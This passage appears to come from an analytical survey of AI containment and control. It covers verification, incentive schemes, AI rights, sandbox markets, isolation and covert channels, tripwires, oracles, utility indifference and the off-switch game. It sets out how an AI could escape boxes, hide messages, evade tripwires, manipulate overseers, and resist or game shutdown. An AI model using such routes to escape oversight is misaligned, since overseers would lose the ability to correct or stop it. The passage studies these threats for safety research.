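"Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" rests part of its argument on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which anything that follows from a set of axioms has a proof. The paper infers that if a safety property of a finite computer has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a powerful AGI may find that way. The inference seems right for a formal model of a computer. But the theorem doesn't guarantee a proof short enough for anyone to find, so a system might be safe without people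 ever being able to show it. The theorem also doesn't establish that the model matches the physical computer.

Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* focuses on that mismatch. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. They showed that the program would not fail through its own bugs, but not that the rover would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

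Biology is harder still. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says that proving synthetic DNA safe for people would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dickson adds that even with a proof, a buyer would need some way to know that it describes the actual machine, with no defects or hidden changes.

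Defenders of the approach answer that a model can be useful without being exact. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), whose many co-authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, sets out a later framework that combines a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier that checks the AI's outputs against both. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* explains that the world model only has to be cautious. The model can put a correct upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting the temperature itself, and a guarantee can be a bound, such as at most a 1% chance of failure.

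For DNA synthesis, the essay proposes comparing each protein a virus can make with each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair could let the virus into a cell, the virus cannot infect anyone. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, so it falls short of complete containment, though that seems a good trade in this case. But the test covers only the harms that someone thought to model, and Dickson points out that DNA can also do damage if someone inserts it directly into human cells.

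In a comment on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro accepts most of Dickson's specific points but draws a different conclusion. He argues that known limits on what can be proved about arbitrary programs matter less than people think, because engineers can design their own systems to be easy to verify. Another commenter replies that this can protect a program from the world, but not the world from the program. A series of innocent-looking requests from the program might trigger an unknown bug in a database on the internet. To rule that out, the proof would have to describe every system the program might interact with.

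People are even harder to describe than databases. A commenter on the essay about critiques asks how anyone could build a cautious but accurate model of human psychology. The essay concedes that the approach does not suit chatbots, because natural language is too open, and recommends it for jobs such as managing electrical grids.

It also restricts the approach to AI that cannot discover and exploit new physical principles. This addresses an objection from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, quoted in Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020), that a proof based on today's physics might become irrelevant when physics changes. But the approach originally promised a guarantee that holds however intelligent the AI is, and with this restriction it no longer offers one.

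The hope that AI would make proofs easier to produce has held up better than the hope for worldwide adoption of verified gatekeepers. ARIA, a British research funding agency, began its Safeguarded AI programme partly to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through such gatekeepers. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that the agency dropped a plan to fund specialised AI for the work because ordinary frontier models were improving so quickly. By May 2026, Ammann judged in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now puts more effort into tools for verifying software and critical infrastructure.

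### Preserving the designers' mistakes

The main objection to immutable safeguards is that they preserve their designers' mistakes. Suppose the $5,000 cap is permanent and a pipe bursts at the venue the day before the conference. The agent finds another hall, but it requires a $6,000 deposit and nobody can raise the limit. Here the trustees can pay from another account. If a permanent rule governed an AI that ran a power grid, people might have no way around it.

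A proof shows only that a system follows its specification, so it does not help with this. Ammann observes that as machines take over more of the checking, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". She also asks how the people affected by a specification can have a say in how it defines acceptable risk.

The usual reply is to make safeguards tamper-proof without making them permanent. Tegmark and Omohundro propose "meta-contracts", which are rules for changing other rules, for example by requiring a vote. They also suggest software with an expiry date. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* adds that people can inspect and revise a written specification but cannot easily see how a model has absorbed the principles in its training. Approvals can also expire, after which the system shuts down or enters a safe mode unless it passes verification again.

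This largely answers the objection, but if the trustees can raise the cap, an agent that persuades them can get it raised. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves expect AGIs to manipulate people through persuasion, bribery or blackmail, and warn against giving small groups too much power. Requiring more signatures or a waiting period makes manipulation harder but also slows the correction of mistakes. Meta-contracts cannot avoid this trade-off, because the topmost rule must be either permanent or open to change.

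A permanent rule is easiest to defend when it is a narrow prohibition and a wrongful refusal does little harm. A broad rule such as the First Law is hard to defend as permanent, because the people writing it would have to foresee every case. A goal that an AI preserves for itself is probably the worst place for a mistake, because the developers may be unable to see it and the AI has a reason to keep it. If the mistake is in an outer layer, people can at least read and edit the file that contains it.

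## Incentives for staying within limits

The cap on its card prevents the charity's agent from overspending. Incentives don't block actions in this way, but they can discourage ones that a machine can't check in advance, such as sending a hotel a misleading message. They work only if someone finds out afterwards and the consequences affect the agent's goal.

### When complying is the better option

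In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith starts from the idea that an AI goes rogue, meaning that it seeks power in ways people would not accept, when its best rogue option looks better to it than its best alternative. "Option control" changes these options without changing the AI's motives. Carlsmith divides it into restricting rogue options, by removing them or making them less likely to succeed, and shaping incentives in other ways, mainly by making good behavior more attractive.

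We can write the comparison as a condition. Let C be the value to the agent of complying, V the value of a successful violation and F the value of a failed one. Let p be the agent's own estimate of its chance of success. An agent that maximises expected value complies when

C > pV + (1 − p)F.

Suppose the conference planner's only goal is to schedule as many talks as possible. Within its budget it can schedule 10. If it got into the charity's savings, it could hire more halls and schedule 100. If it tried and failed, the trustees would switch it off and there would be no talks. If the agent thinks its chance of success is p, it expects 100p talks from trying, so it leaves the savings alone when 10 > 100p, or when p is below 10%.

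If the agent puts its chance of success at 15%, the trustees can either secure the savings account better, so that the chance falls to 5%, or offer a bigger conference next spring, with 30 talks instead of this year's 10. With the bigger conference, the agent would comply at any chance of success below 30%.

That assumes the agent believes the trustees. If it thinks there is only a 50% chance that they will keep their promise, and expects no talks if they break it, the offer is worth 0.5 × 30 = 15. The threshold then drops to 15%, so an agent that puts its chances at 15% is indifferent. The trustees could raise the offer's value to 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 10 = 20 by guaranteeing 10 talks even if the larger conference falls through.

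The trustees could also make failure worse for the agent. If a failed violation were worth −50 to the agent instead of 0, the original 10 talks would deter any attempt with less than a 40% chance of success. Carlsmith is very wary of this kind of deterrence because he thinks AI systems may well be moral patients and fears that threats between powerful agents could lead to extreme destruction. He is more open to withholding a benefit, which he sees as different from trying to cause harm, just as refusing to pay a plumber who tries to steal from you is different from trying to hurt him.

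### Bostrom's reward tokens

Bostrom's incentive methods include making an AI depend on cooperation with other AIs, and raising one among people in the hope that it picks up their norms. His most precise proposal, as IEET summarises it, is an AI whose final goal is to receive cryptographic reward tokens, which are sequences of numbers that act as keys to ciphers. People would create the tokens before building the AI, store them securely and destroy them if the AI tried to take them.

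The AI's goal would have an upper limit. The first token would provide 99% of the maximum possible satisfaction, the second 99% of what remained, and so on. At any point, the next token would be worth about a hundred times as much as all the later ones combined. The AI would therefore have little reason to risk losing the next token on an elaborate plan to obtain a billion.

Bostrom supposes that defecting carries at least a 2% risk of losing the next token, and cooperating less than a 1% risk. If losing a token ends the supply, these risks make cooperating the better choice. Defecting would be worth at most 98% of the remaining satisfaction, even if success brought every remaining token. Cooperating brings the next token with a probability above 99%, and that token alone is worth 99% of the remaining satisfaction. Cooperating is therefore worth more than 0.99 × 0.99, or 98.01%, even before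 counting later tokens.

Bostrom still had doubts. An AI that distrusts the people who hand out the tokens, or worries that someone will replace them, might take dangerous precautions to protect its supply. People might also reward the wrong behavior because they can't tell whether the AI's work is good for them. He also raised more esoteric problems, such as an AI that suspects it is living in a simulation.

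The scheme also requires that developers can give an AI exactly this goal. If they could do that reliably, they would already have solved much of motivation selection.

Carlsmith considers the more common case, in which developers don't know what their AI wants. They could offer it things that help with many goals, such as computing power or some control over what happens to future copies of it. They could also store the AI and promise to reward it later, once better tools reveal its motives. The AI's response to an offer can also tell developers something about its motives. For example, an AI may claim that it only wants to help users, then accept free computing time and use it for something bizarre.

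A reward must also improve the agent's best compliant option by more than it improves its best rogue option. Developers can achieve this by rewarding only behavior they can verify. For example, an AI that confesses to deliberately failing a test can prove it by doing the task. Even a legal protection given to every AI can help, because an AI that overthrew the legal order would probably no longer need the protection.

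### Penalties for a system with copies

In *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?*, Dennett (2019) argued against building conscious, humanlike agents and preferred something closer to an oracle, with no fear of death. Conscious Entities' *Consciousness Not Needed* (2019), a critical response to Dennett, discusses the point that digital systems are in a sense immortal. If people can restore a system from a copy, it is hard to see what punishment would mean to it.

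Suppose the conference planner has a backup copy that will schedule the usual 10 talks if the trustees switch off the original. A failed violation is then worth 10, the same as complying. The agent loses nothing by trying, so under the compliance condition any chance of success above zero makes the attempt worthwhile.

Conscious Entities describes as bleak the suggestion that we can't trust anyone beyond the reach of prison or the death penalty, and asks whether morality has other grounds. Morality surely does have other grounds for people, but for an AI this reply depends on the system having good motives, and incentives are supposed to work even if it doesn't have them.

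It is more useful to penalise something that all the copies share. The trustees could cancel the conference after any attempt on the savings, whichever copy made it. A failed violation would then be worth 0 again, as long as no copy could organise the conference elsewhere. Being able to store a system also makes some rewards easier to deliver, since developers can bring back an AI years later and give it what they owe.

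### Goals without an upper bound

Some agents might value a successful violation so highly that no feasible reward would deter them. If the charity's savings would pay for a million talks instead of 100, an offer of 30 talks would hold the agent back only if its chance of success were below 0.003%.

Bostrom's tokens avoid this problem by giving the AI a goal with an upper limit. Carlsmith points out that an AI could also have several motives, and that modest resources would nearly satisfy some of them. Suppose complying with a decent offer gave an AI 90% of what it would gain by seizing power, and a failed attempt to seize power gave it nothing. It would then comply unless its chance of success exceeded 90%.

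Long-term, insatiable goals are the hardest to satisfy and the most likely to make an AI seek power. People would have to offer the AI even more to comply if other AIs made competing offers for its help, or if it became more capable. If a violation had a 95% chance of success, they would have to offer more than 95% of what success would bring the AI. Carlsmith is therefore most hopeful about rewarding earlier, weaker systems, whose work could help researchers make later ones safe. This seems right, though it means incentives are weakest for the systems people would most want to restrain.

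### Whether the agent can believe the offer

Carlsmith separates two parts of the credibility problem. People have to make sure that they will give the AI what they promised, and they have to give it enough evidence that they will. A laboratory can usually keep a promise about how it will treat a system next week, but a promise that depends on future laws, or on who will be running the laboratory in 20 years, is much harder to keep.

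An AI with accurate beliefs about the world should find an honest offer easier to believe than a false one. But a lab controls almost everything its systems see, and it may test them with invented situations and fake opportunities to misbehave. In one Anthropic experiment, researchers offered to deploy a model and let it spend at least 60% of its time coding, as thanks for revealing its true goal. Carlsmith believes they never followed through.

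Fake opportunities help developers discover how a system behaves when it thinks it can misbehave without being caught, but they also make genuine offers harder to believe. If the conference planner thought the trustees had only a 10% chance of keeping their promise of 30 talks, the offer would be worth 3 talks, so it would do better to refuse and keep the original 10.

Carlsmith suggests that developers build a record of keeping their word to AIs and put evidence of it in sources that are hard to fake, such as official public records. They could also set up a channel for serious offers and never use it for tests or lies. He is fairly optimistic that capable AIs would recognise a sincere offer. He notes that the payment need not be certain, so long as it is likely enough to change the agent's decision.

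### Confinement as a reason to leave

Another objection is that confinement creates the danger it is meant to prevent. An AGI spread across thousands of computers has little reason to care if someone turns one of them off. An AGI confined to a single machine has a much stronger reason to resist being shut down, because one switch can end all its work.

The argument has some force, because confinement can reduce the value of complying as well as the chance of a successful violation. Suppose the conference planner can schedule 10 talks and has an 8% chance of getting into the savings. It complies, because 10 is more than 8% of 100. The trustees then restrict it to 2 talks. If its chance of success falls to 1%, it still complies. But if the chance falls only to 5%, the violation is worth 5 talks on average, which is more than 2, so the restrictions have made the agent more likely to break the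 rules.

Giving an AGI more freedom would not necessarily make it safe. An AGI on thousands of computers may have little to fear from people because they can no longer stop it. It may also want more computers, since computing power is an instrumental goal for many agents. The objection better supports checking how much each restriction disadvantages the agent, and offering the agent better terms where a restriction makes compliance much less attractive.

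### Legal rights for AI systems

Incentives can also come from society. *Superintelligence 13* mentions the economist Robin Hanson's argument for controlling AIs by integrating them into human institutions. Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) proposes giving AGIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. Corporations already have these rights, and the proposal does not depend on whether AIs are conscious.

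Salib and Goldstein are mainly concerned with AIs of "moderate power", which could seriously threaten humanity but could also lose. They model people and AIs as two players who can each attack the other or leave it alone. An attack by people includes shutting an AI down, retraining it or controlling it totally. The payoffs are illustrative:

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
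| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

In this prisoner's dilemma, the AI gets a higher payoff by attacking, whether or not people attack. It gets 1,000 instead of 0 if they do, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if they don't. The same is true for people, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 in peace. Threatening the AI with legal penalties makes no difference, because it already expects people to shut it down.

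A right not to be shut down might help, but Salib and Goldstein think it would be fragile. In one version of their model, people make an AI work for them but treat it well enough that obeying is worth 1,500 to it, and they keep 3,500. The AI prefers 1,500 to the 1,000 it would get from war, and people prefer 3,500 to the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such arrangement would work, because giving the AI more than 1,000 would leave people with less than 3,000. The AI might also expect people to withdraw a right that costs them money.

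Contracts are different because both sides gain. For example, an AI might develop a vaccine in exchange for computing time. Courts can enforce small bargains like this, but they could not enforce a contract not to attack, because no court would be left to hear the victim's case after a successful attack. The benefits of small bargains add up. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades bring each side 5,001, slightly more than a successful attack would.

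Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the tendency to value later gains less, and say that including it would generally just mean that more trades are needed. But more trades are not always enough. If each trade counts 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000. In their example, peace is worth more than a successful attack only if the discount is below 0.06% per trade. A discount that low may be realistic if trades are frequent, but it is an extra condition.

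Peace also requires trust. As the paper acknowledges, mutual attack remains an equilibrium, meaning that each side does best to attack if it expects the other to. Suppose future trade is worth W to the AI, and it thinks there is a probability q that people will keep trading. Trading is then worth qW and attacking is worth 5,000q + 1,000(1 − q), so the AI prefers trade when

q > 1,000 / (W − 4,000).

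The AI must be 99.9% sure that people will not attack if W is 5,001, but only about 17% sure if W is 10,000. Salib and Goldstein hope that legal rights would provide some of this confidence by showing that people intend to cooperate.

Some evidence for this argument comes from conflicts between people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less conflict between the two groups today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These findings are encouraging, but the comparison is limited because neither side could copy itself or improve its own intelligence.

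An AI with property could buy computing power, weapons or political influence. It might cooperate until it was strong enough to win easily, and then attack. Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to an AI's rights, such as bans on buying weapons and on self-improvement without human oversight. An AI with wealth and contracts would have something to lose, so courts could scale the punishment to the violation. The courts would judge a violation by how far it helped the AI towards ungovernable power, because it might not have harmed anyone yet.

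Even an off-switch that worked only some of the time would help by making an attack riskier for the AI. But Salib and Goldstein accept that the incentives they propose would fail with an AI that could defeat people with almost no loss to itself and had nothing to gain from trade.

Salib and Goldstein's proposal to give AIs rights is hard to reconcile with strict containment, because a strictly contained AI cannot trade freely. They would rather grant rights too early than too late, and argue that people would override those rights after a sufficiently frightening event. That reassurance seems weak, because such an event may come too late. The case for rights is stronger where people have already lost reliable control of an AI than where containment still works.

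### Sandbox economies

Trade can be combined with containment. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a market in which AI agents trade with each other inside a sandbox. The researchers, from Google DeepMind, worry that AGI might first emerge from a group of agents, none of which is an AGI. For instance, one agent might find company filings, another extract the figures and a third analyse them, together producing a financial report that none could write alone. Tests of the individual agents could miss such abilities.

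Information and actions would enter or leave the market only through monitored gateways. Inside it, several rules would make harmful behavior less profitable:

- **Payment** would depend on following safety rules as well as finishing the task.
- **Taxes** would make agents pay for harm to others. An agent that filled a shared database with text that was 95% redundant would pay a high fee, because it would make everyone else's searches slower and less accurate.
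- **Identity** would link each agent to a verified legal owner, including agents that other agents helped to create.
- **Reputation** would determine what an agent could do, and an agent that broke trust would quickly lose access.
- **Bonds** would put money at risk. An agent would deposit a sum before taking on a high-stakes task and lose it if an independent AI overseer found malice or negligence.
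- **Audit** would rely on a tamper-resistant record of decisions and transactions, so that investigators could trace harm back through a chain of agents.

The harder cheating is to detect, the larger the bond must be. Suppose the conference planner could gain $500 by cheating a hotel and has a 20% chance of getting caught, in which case it gains nothing and loses its bond. The expected gain from cheating is 0.8 × $500 = $400, so the bond must exceed $2,000 for the expected loss to be larger. If the chance of detection were only 5%, the bond would have to exceed $9,500.

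A bond has no direct effect on an agent whose goal does not depend on money. It can still influence the charity, which would lose the deposit and so has a reason to supervise or replace the agent. That is one reason the link between agents and legal owners matters. An agent that could return under a new identity would also escape its bad reputation.

Tomašev and colleagues discuss several ways the market could fail. Safety checks cost money, so reckless agents could undercut careful ones unless customers can tell them apart and will pay more for the careful ones. Agents might also learn to stay just below the level of activity that triggers an investigation, so Tomašev and colleagues propose keeping some triggers secret. Agents can also collude without exchanging messages. Pricing algorithms have learned to keep prices high by reacting to the market, and an audit that looked only for suspicious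 messages would miss this.

The sandbox has a more basic problem, which Tomašev and colleagues call leakage. The market is useful only if its work affects the outside world, but every gateway that allows this is also a possible way out. People could approve the most important outputs, but agents might manipulate the reviewers or work too fast for them. The central registry and records are another weakness, since anyone who took control of them could disable the safeguards or use those safeguards against others.

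Many of these measures do not yet exist in usable form, and the paper recommends starting with narrow markets that people can control. Besides incentives, it proposes running each agent in its own sandbox and letting authorised overseers stop both the agent and any work it has passed on to others.

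## Isolation, tripwires and off-switches

Rewards and bonds leave an agent able to break the rules, so they work only if it decides that doing so isn't worthwhile. The charity may also want protections in case the agent decides otherwise. It could run its conference planner on a laptop with no network connection, limit it to answering questions, or choose a less capable model. It could also install a program that stops the agent at the first suspicious step, and keep an off-switch. Each of these measures relies on some assumption about the agent or the people around it.

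### Physical isolation

A laptop with no network connection cannot email a hotel or pay a deposit, but it still affects its surroundings in other ways. Isolation works only if the designers have thought of all of them. Yampolskiy gives the example of an AI that uses its computer's cooling fan to send messages in Morse code. Babcock and colleagues add that an AGI could vary its computation to leave a pattern in the record of its power use, or hide messages in images it produces. If such a message asks someone outside the project to plug in a cable, that person may not see the danger.

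Babcock and colleagues expected an AGI to need many computers in one data centre, connected to each other but not to the internet. The graphics processors that do much of the computing are a weak point, because their driver software is complicated and needs deep access to the hardware. Even a physically isolated system would therefore rely partly on sandboxing software.

This is why they want several layers of different kinds, such as limits built into the programming language, limits set by the operating system, and a virtual machine around both. Suppose each of two layers has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that the agent can exploit. If the flaws are independent, the agent has a 1% chance of getting through both. If the layers are two copies of the same product, they have the same flaws and the chance is still 10%.

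### Chalmers's argument about leaks

In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers considered an ideal form of isolation, in which AI systems live in a simulated world and nothing can leak out. People could study the systems there and release only the benign ones. Chalmers concluded that a truly leakproof world is impossible, or at least pointless:

1. An AI is useful or interesting to people only if it has some effect on them.
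2. At the very least, they have to observe it.
3. Observing it lets information out of the simulated world, and that information affects them.
4. A fully sealed system is therefore useless, and a useful system is not fully sealed.

Chalmers then argued that a leak of information can become an escape, because the people running the simulation can presumably choose to give the AI more access. An AI far more intelligent than them could promise to cure diseases, or work out from human psychology which messages would persuade them. In Yudkowsky's box experiments, a person playing the AI managed to persuade someone to release it. Even an AI that could not talk to its observers might behave in whatever way would get it released, if it had read enough human writing.

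Designers would therefore also have to stop information from leaking in. They cannot do this completely, because they build the simulated world and its quirks are evidence about them.

The claim that observation lets information out is hard to dispute, but it rules out only a system with no output at all. A trustee who reads one word a month from the conference planner is affected by it, though probably not much. The argument about escape is weaker the less a system can output. It also assumes that the system is much more intelligent than the people containing it. Chalmers thought a superintelligence that wanted to escape almost certainly would, but that isolation was more likely to work on early systems near the human level.

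For those systems, Chalmers suggested running the simulated physics and the agents' minds as separate programs, so that agents who examined their own bodies would find no brains. This would make it harder for them to improve themselves. If they seemed dangerous, people could slow the simulation down while they worked on other designs. Chalmers was more reluctant to switch it off, because doing so would be a form of genocide if the systems were conscious.

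In *The Singularity: A Reply to Commentators*, Chalmers also questions Yampolskiy's view that people should never release an AI, even one they have reason to believe is benign. He argues that someone will probably build an unconfined AI eventually, and that it would be better if the first one were benign.

### Oracles and the length of an answer

Even if a useful system must have some output, its designers can choose what kind. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an oracle as an AI that does nothing in the world except answer questions. The conference planner could be an oracle that recommends a hotel and leaves the booking to a trustee.

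An oracle's safety depends on people judging its answers well. *Risks and Mitigation Strategies for Oracle AI* (2013) warns that people remain vulnerable to traps and manipulation, or may become dependent on the system. It still calls oracles "strictly safer" than general AIs. That seems right for two versions of the same system used by the same people, since the general version can also answer questions. But people might check an oracle's advice less carefully because they think it is safe.

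One precaution is to keep an AI's answers short, which limits the number of different messages it can send. A yes/no answer allows 2 messages, and *n* such answers allow 2ⁿ, so twenty allow 1,048,576. A 100-character reply using only the 26 letters and a space allows more than 10¹⁴³.

If an AI can answer a question with only two possible messages, people can decide in advance what they would do after each one, and not ask the question if either would lead to something dangerous. They cannot do this for a million possible messages.

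The count includes only the intended channel. If the oracle can also choose which of the next 60 seconds to answer in, one yes/no answer can convey any of 120 messages, and twenty answers can convey any of about 4 × 10⁴¹. If the operators think of this channel, they can close it by holding every answer until a fixed time.

A short answer can also do great harm if it is false. If a trustee asks whether the roof of a hall is safe, a false "yes" could kill 200 people. Bostrom suggested building several oracles with slightly different code and information, and showing people an answer only when all the oracles agree. This helps against an error or hidden aim that only one oracle has, but not if they all have the same reason to give the same false answer.

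If an oracle's goal is to give as many correct answers as possible, it has a reason to acquire more computers and to get people to ask easier questions. It would therefore need a box as well as a limit on what it can say.

### Limits on ability

Developers can stunt a system by withholding knowledge as well as by giving it slower hardware. Babcock and colleagues would keep a contained AGI away from personal information about the researchers, books on psychology and negotiation, and manuals for the computers it runs on. Researchers have an advantage over ordinary security engineers because they control everything the system learns from.

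It is hard to know how much a system can infer from the rest. Novels contain a lot of psychology, and an AGI that can run experiments may work out its situation without reading about it. Babcock and colleagues report that Yudkowsky has speculated that a superintelligence could learn much of how the world works from very little data, but that Dileep George, a co-founder of the AI company Vicarious, argued that acquiring knowledge takes a lot of gradual observation. Theoretical work had not settled the question by 2017.

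A narrower form of stunting hides only the off-switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) lists "ignorance" among the proposed solutions to the shutdown problem, because an agent that cannot learn that shutdown is possible will not resist it. That might work for a program that knows only a simple game, but it is hard to imagine it working for an agent that has read enough to plan a conference, since many texts mention switching computers off.

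Stunting also assumes that the AI can do its useful work without the dangerous ability. A planner that knows nothing about persuasion cannot manipulate the trustees, but it will also struggle to negotiate a hotel discount.

### Tripwires

Babcock and colleagues distinguish semantic tripwires, which monitor the content of an AI's thoughts or plans, from technical ones, which monitor how the program runs. A plan to deceive the developers might trigger a semantic tripwire, while a technical one might respond when the AI modifies its own code or when code runs somewhere it shouldn't.

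Designers of semantic tripwires need to know how the AI represents its plans, so in 2017 Babcock and colleagues thought it was too early to design specific ones. They recommended working on technical tripwires. They also thought research on honeypots, which are fake targets that attract intruders, could help developers build false escape routes with alarms on them.

Tripwires can be valuable even if they miss many escape attempts. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success. An agent that can make 300 attempts without consequences has a 95% chance of escaping. If a tripwire catches half of the failed attempts, and the agent can make no more attempts once caught, its chance of escaping falls to about 2%.

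That calculation depends on people leaving the system off after an alarm. If the tripwire checks 10,000 harmless actions a day and wrongly flags 0.1% of them, staff will deal with ten false alarms a day, or 3,650 a year. If the agent makes one real attempt that year, staff may well restart it as usual. Babcock and colleagues worry that developers will ignore or disable a tripwire that seems to give false alarms.

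Tripwires also depend on a recognisable warning sign appearing before the harm. An unexpected change to a file is easy to detect, but a persuasive email to a hotel looks much like any other email.

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes building a tripwire into the agent's goal. An agent that wanted to be shut down would press its off-button as soon as it could reach it. If it worked out how to escape human control, it would shut itself down instead of harming anyone. The main objection is that such an agent might manipulate people into shutting it down. The conference planner, for instance, might threaten the speakers until a trustee switched it off. *Shutdown-seeking AI* argues this problem is not so serious. It seems most worrying for an agent that cannot reach the button but can alarm the people who can.

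### Making an agent indifferent to shutdown

An off-switch works only if the agent leaves it alone. An agent can usually achieve more of its goal by staying in operation, which gives it an instrumental reason to avoid shutdown, although a 2026 critique disputes the arguments for this. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, looked for a utility function, a numerical measure of how much an agent values each outcome, that would remove this reason. They required that the agent should:

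- shut down when someone presses the button
- not try to prevent anyone from pressing it
- not press the button itself or cause anyone else to
- build other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands
- otherwise pursue its normal goal.

Soares and colleagues reject the idea of penalising the agent for deception and for blocking the button, because the agent would still want to influence its programmers and would look for methods the penalty did not cover. They compare the penalty to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns the bread.

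They instead consider what value the agent should place on shutting down. Suppose the conference planner will schedule 10 talks if nobody presses the button, and there is a 20% chance that the trustees will press it. Let *c* be the value to the agent of shutting down when the trustees press the button. If the agent behaves normally, its expected value is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2*c*. It could also hide a mistake so that the trustees never press the button, but it would then schedule only 9 talks. It therefore hides the mistake if *c* is below 5.

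If the agent could hide the mistake without losing any value, it would have a reason to do so whenever *c* is below 10. If *c* is above 10, the agent has a reason to make the trustees press the button, for instance by alarming them. Soares and colleagues warn that such an agent might cause harm on purpose. Setting *c* to exactly 10 removes both incentives, because the agent then expects the same value whether or not anyone presses the button.

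*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) introduced the idea of the same name with a guard who keeps a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI that turns against people. Normally the AI would have to take control of the explosives or the guard before it could turn against them. If it valued its own destruction as highly as success, it would most likely leave the explosives and the guard alone, because a plan with fewer steps is easier to carry out.

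Armstrong's method does not require anyone to understand the AI's goal. When the shutdown event happens, it replaces the original value of an outcome, *u*, with

*v* = *u* − *U*₁ + *U*₀,

where *U*₁ is the value the agent expected if the event happened and *U*₀ the value it expected if it did not. In the conference example, shutdown means no talks, so *v* = 0 − 0 + 10 = 10. Armstrong proves that, until the event, an agent that maximises *v* makes the same decisions however likely the event is.

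The proof covers events whose probability the agent cannot change, such as the outcome of a quantum measurement. A person pressing a button is different, because the agent's actions may affect when the person presses it. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* simulates an example from Soares and colleagues in which the agent exploits this influence. Suppose the planner can bet its whole budget on a 10% chance of winning enough for 20 talks, with no talks if it loses. The bet yields 2 talks on average, far fewer than the 10 it could schedule safely.

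Before betting, though, the agent builds a mechanical arm that will press the button if the bet loses. Now the button stays unpressed only if the agent wins. When the arm presses it, the correction compensates the agent with the value it would have expected without a press, which is 20 talks. The bet is therefore worth 20 talks whether the agent wins or loses. In the simulations, an agent with this kind of correction always gambles, even at bad odds.

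An indifferent agent also has no reason to keep the button working. It might take the button's battery for something else, or pass its job to a second agent that has no button. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines a simple version of indifference that compensates the agent only after it reaches a situation in which someone can press the button, so the agent may still prefer to avoid those situations. In one example, it accepts shutdown only because avoiding the button would leave it slightly worse off.

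A later version, causal indifference, has the agent evaluate each plan as though the instruction were set from outside and nothing the agent did could influence it, so the mechanical arm brings no benefit. If the instruction is to continue, the bet is worth 2 talks and the safe plan 10. *Human Control* (2023) explains that this version also encourages an agent to prepare for shutdown and to avoid building agents that would disobey. But it gives the agent no incentive to keep people properly informed. The planner could fail to mention that it had paid the wrong hotel, and the trustees would not know they had a reason to press the button.

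According to Arbital's *Utility indifference*, it is an open problem how to build an AI that switches goals when a button is pressed but doesn't want to cause or prevent the press.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models an agent that wants whatever the human wants but is unsure what that is. The agent is considering an action and has three choices. It can act at once, bypassing the human. It can defer by announcing the action and letting the human either allow it or switch the agent off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

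Suppose the conference planner is set to book a large hall. It estimates a 90% chance that the booking is worth +10 to the charity and a 10% chance that it is worth −20. The trustees know which value is correct, and a faultless trustee would allow the booking only if it was worth +10.

| Agent's choice | Booking is good (90%) | Booking is bad (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | 7 |
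| Defer to a faultless human | +10 | 0 | 9 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Deferring is better by 2 because it gives a 10% chance of avoiding a loss of 20. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an agent of this kind never does worse by deferring to a human who makes no mistakes, and does strictly better if it thinks the action might be either good or bad. The agent defers because it can learn about its own goal from the human's decision, so it doesn't have to value obedience.

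People make mistakes, however. Suppose the trustee makes the wrong decision at rate *e*, whether the booking is good or bad. A good booking then goes ahead with probability 1 − *e*, and a bad one with probability *e*. Deferring is worth

0.9 × (1 − *e*) × 10 + 0.1 × *e* × (−20) = 9 − 11*e*.

This exceeds 7 only if *e* is below 2/11, or about 18%. If the trustee is wrong more often than that, the agent does better by bypassing the off-switch.

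Wängberg and colleagues give a general formula that allows different error rates for good and bad actions. In this example, if the trustee never blocks a good booking but allows every bad one, deferring is worth 7, the same as acting at once. If the trustee stops every bad booking but blocks more than 22% of the good ones, deferring is worth less than 7, so the agent has more reason to bypass an overcautious trustee than an inattentive one.

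Sometimes we would want the agent to bypass a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off-switch, because it is clear what the car should do and the toddler is likely to press the switch for no good reason.

They also work out the case in which the agent's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Deferring then beats the agent's best alternative by

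Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(*C*).

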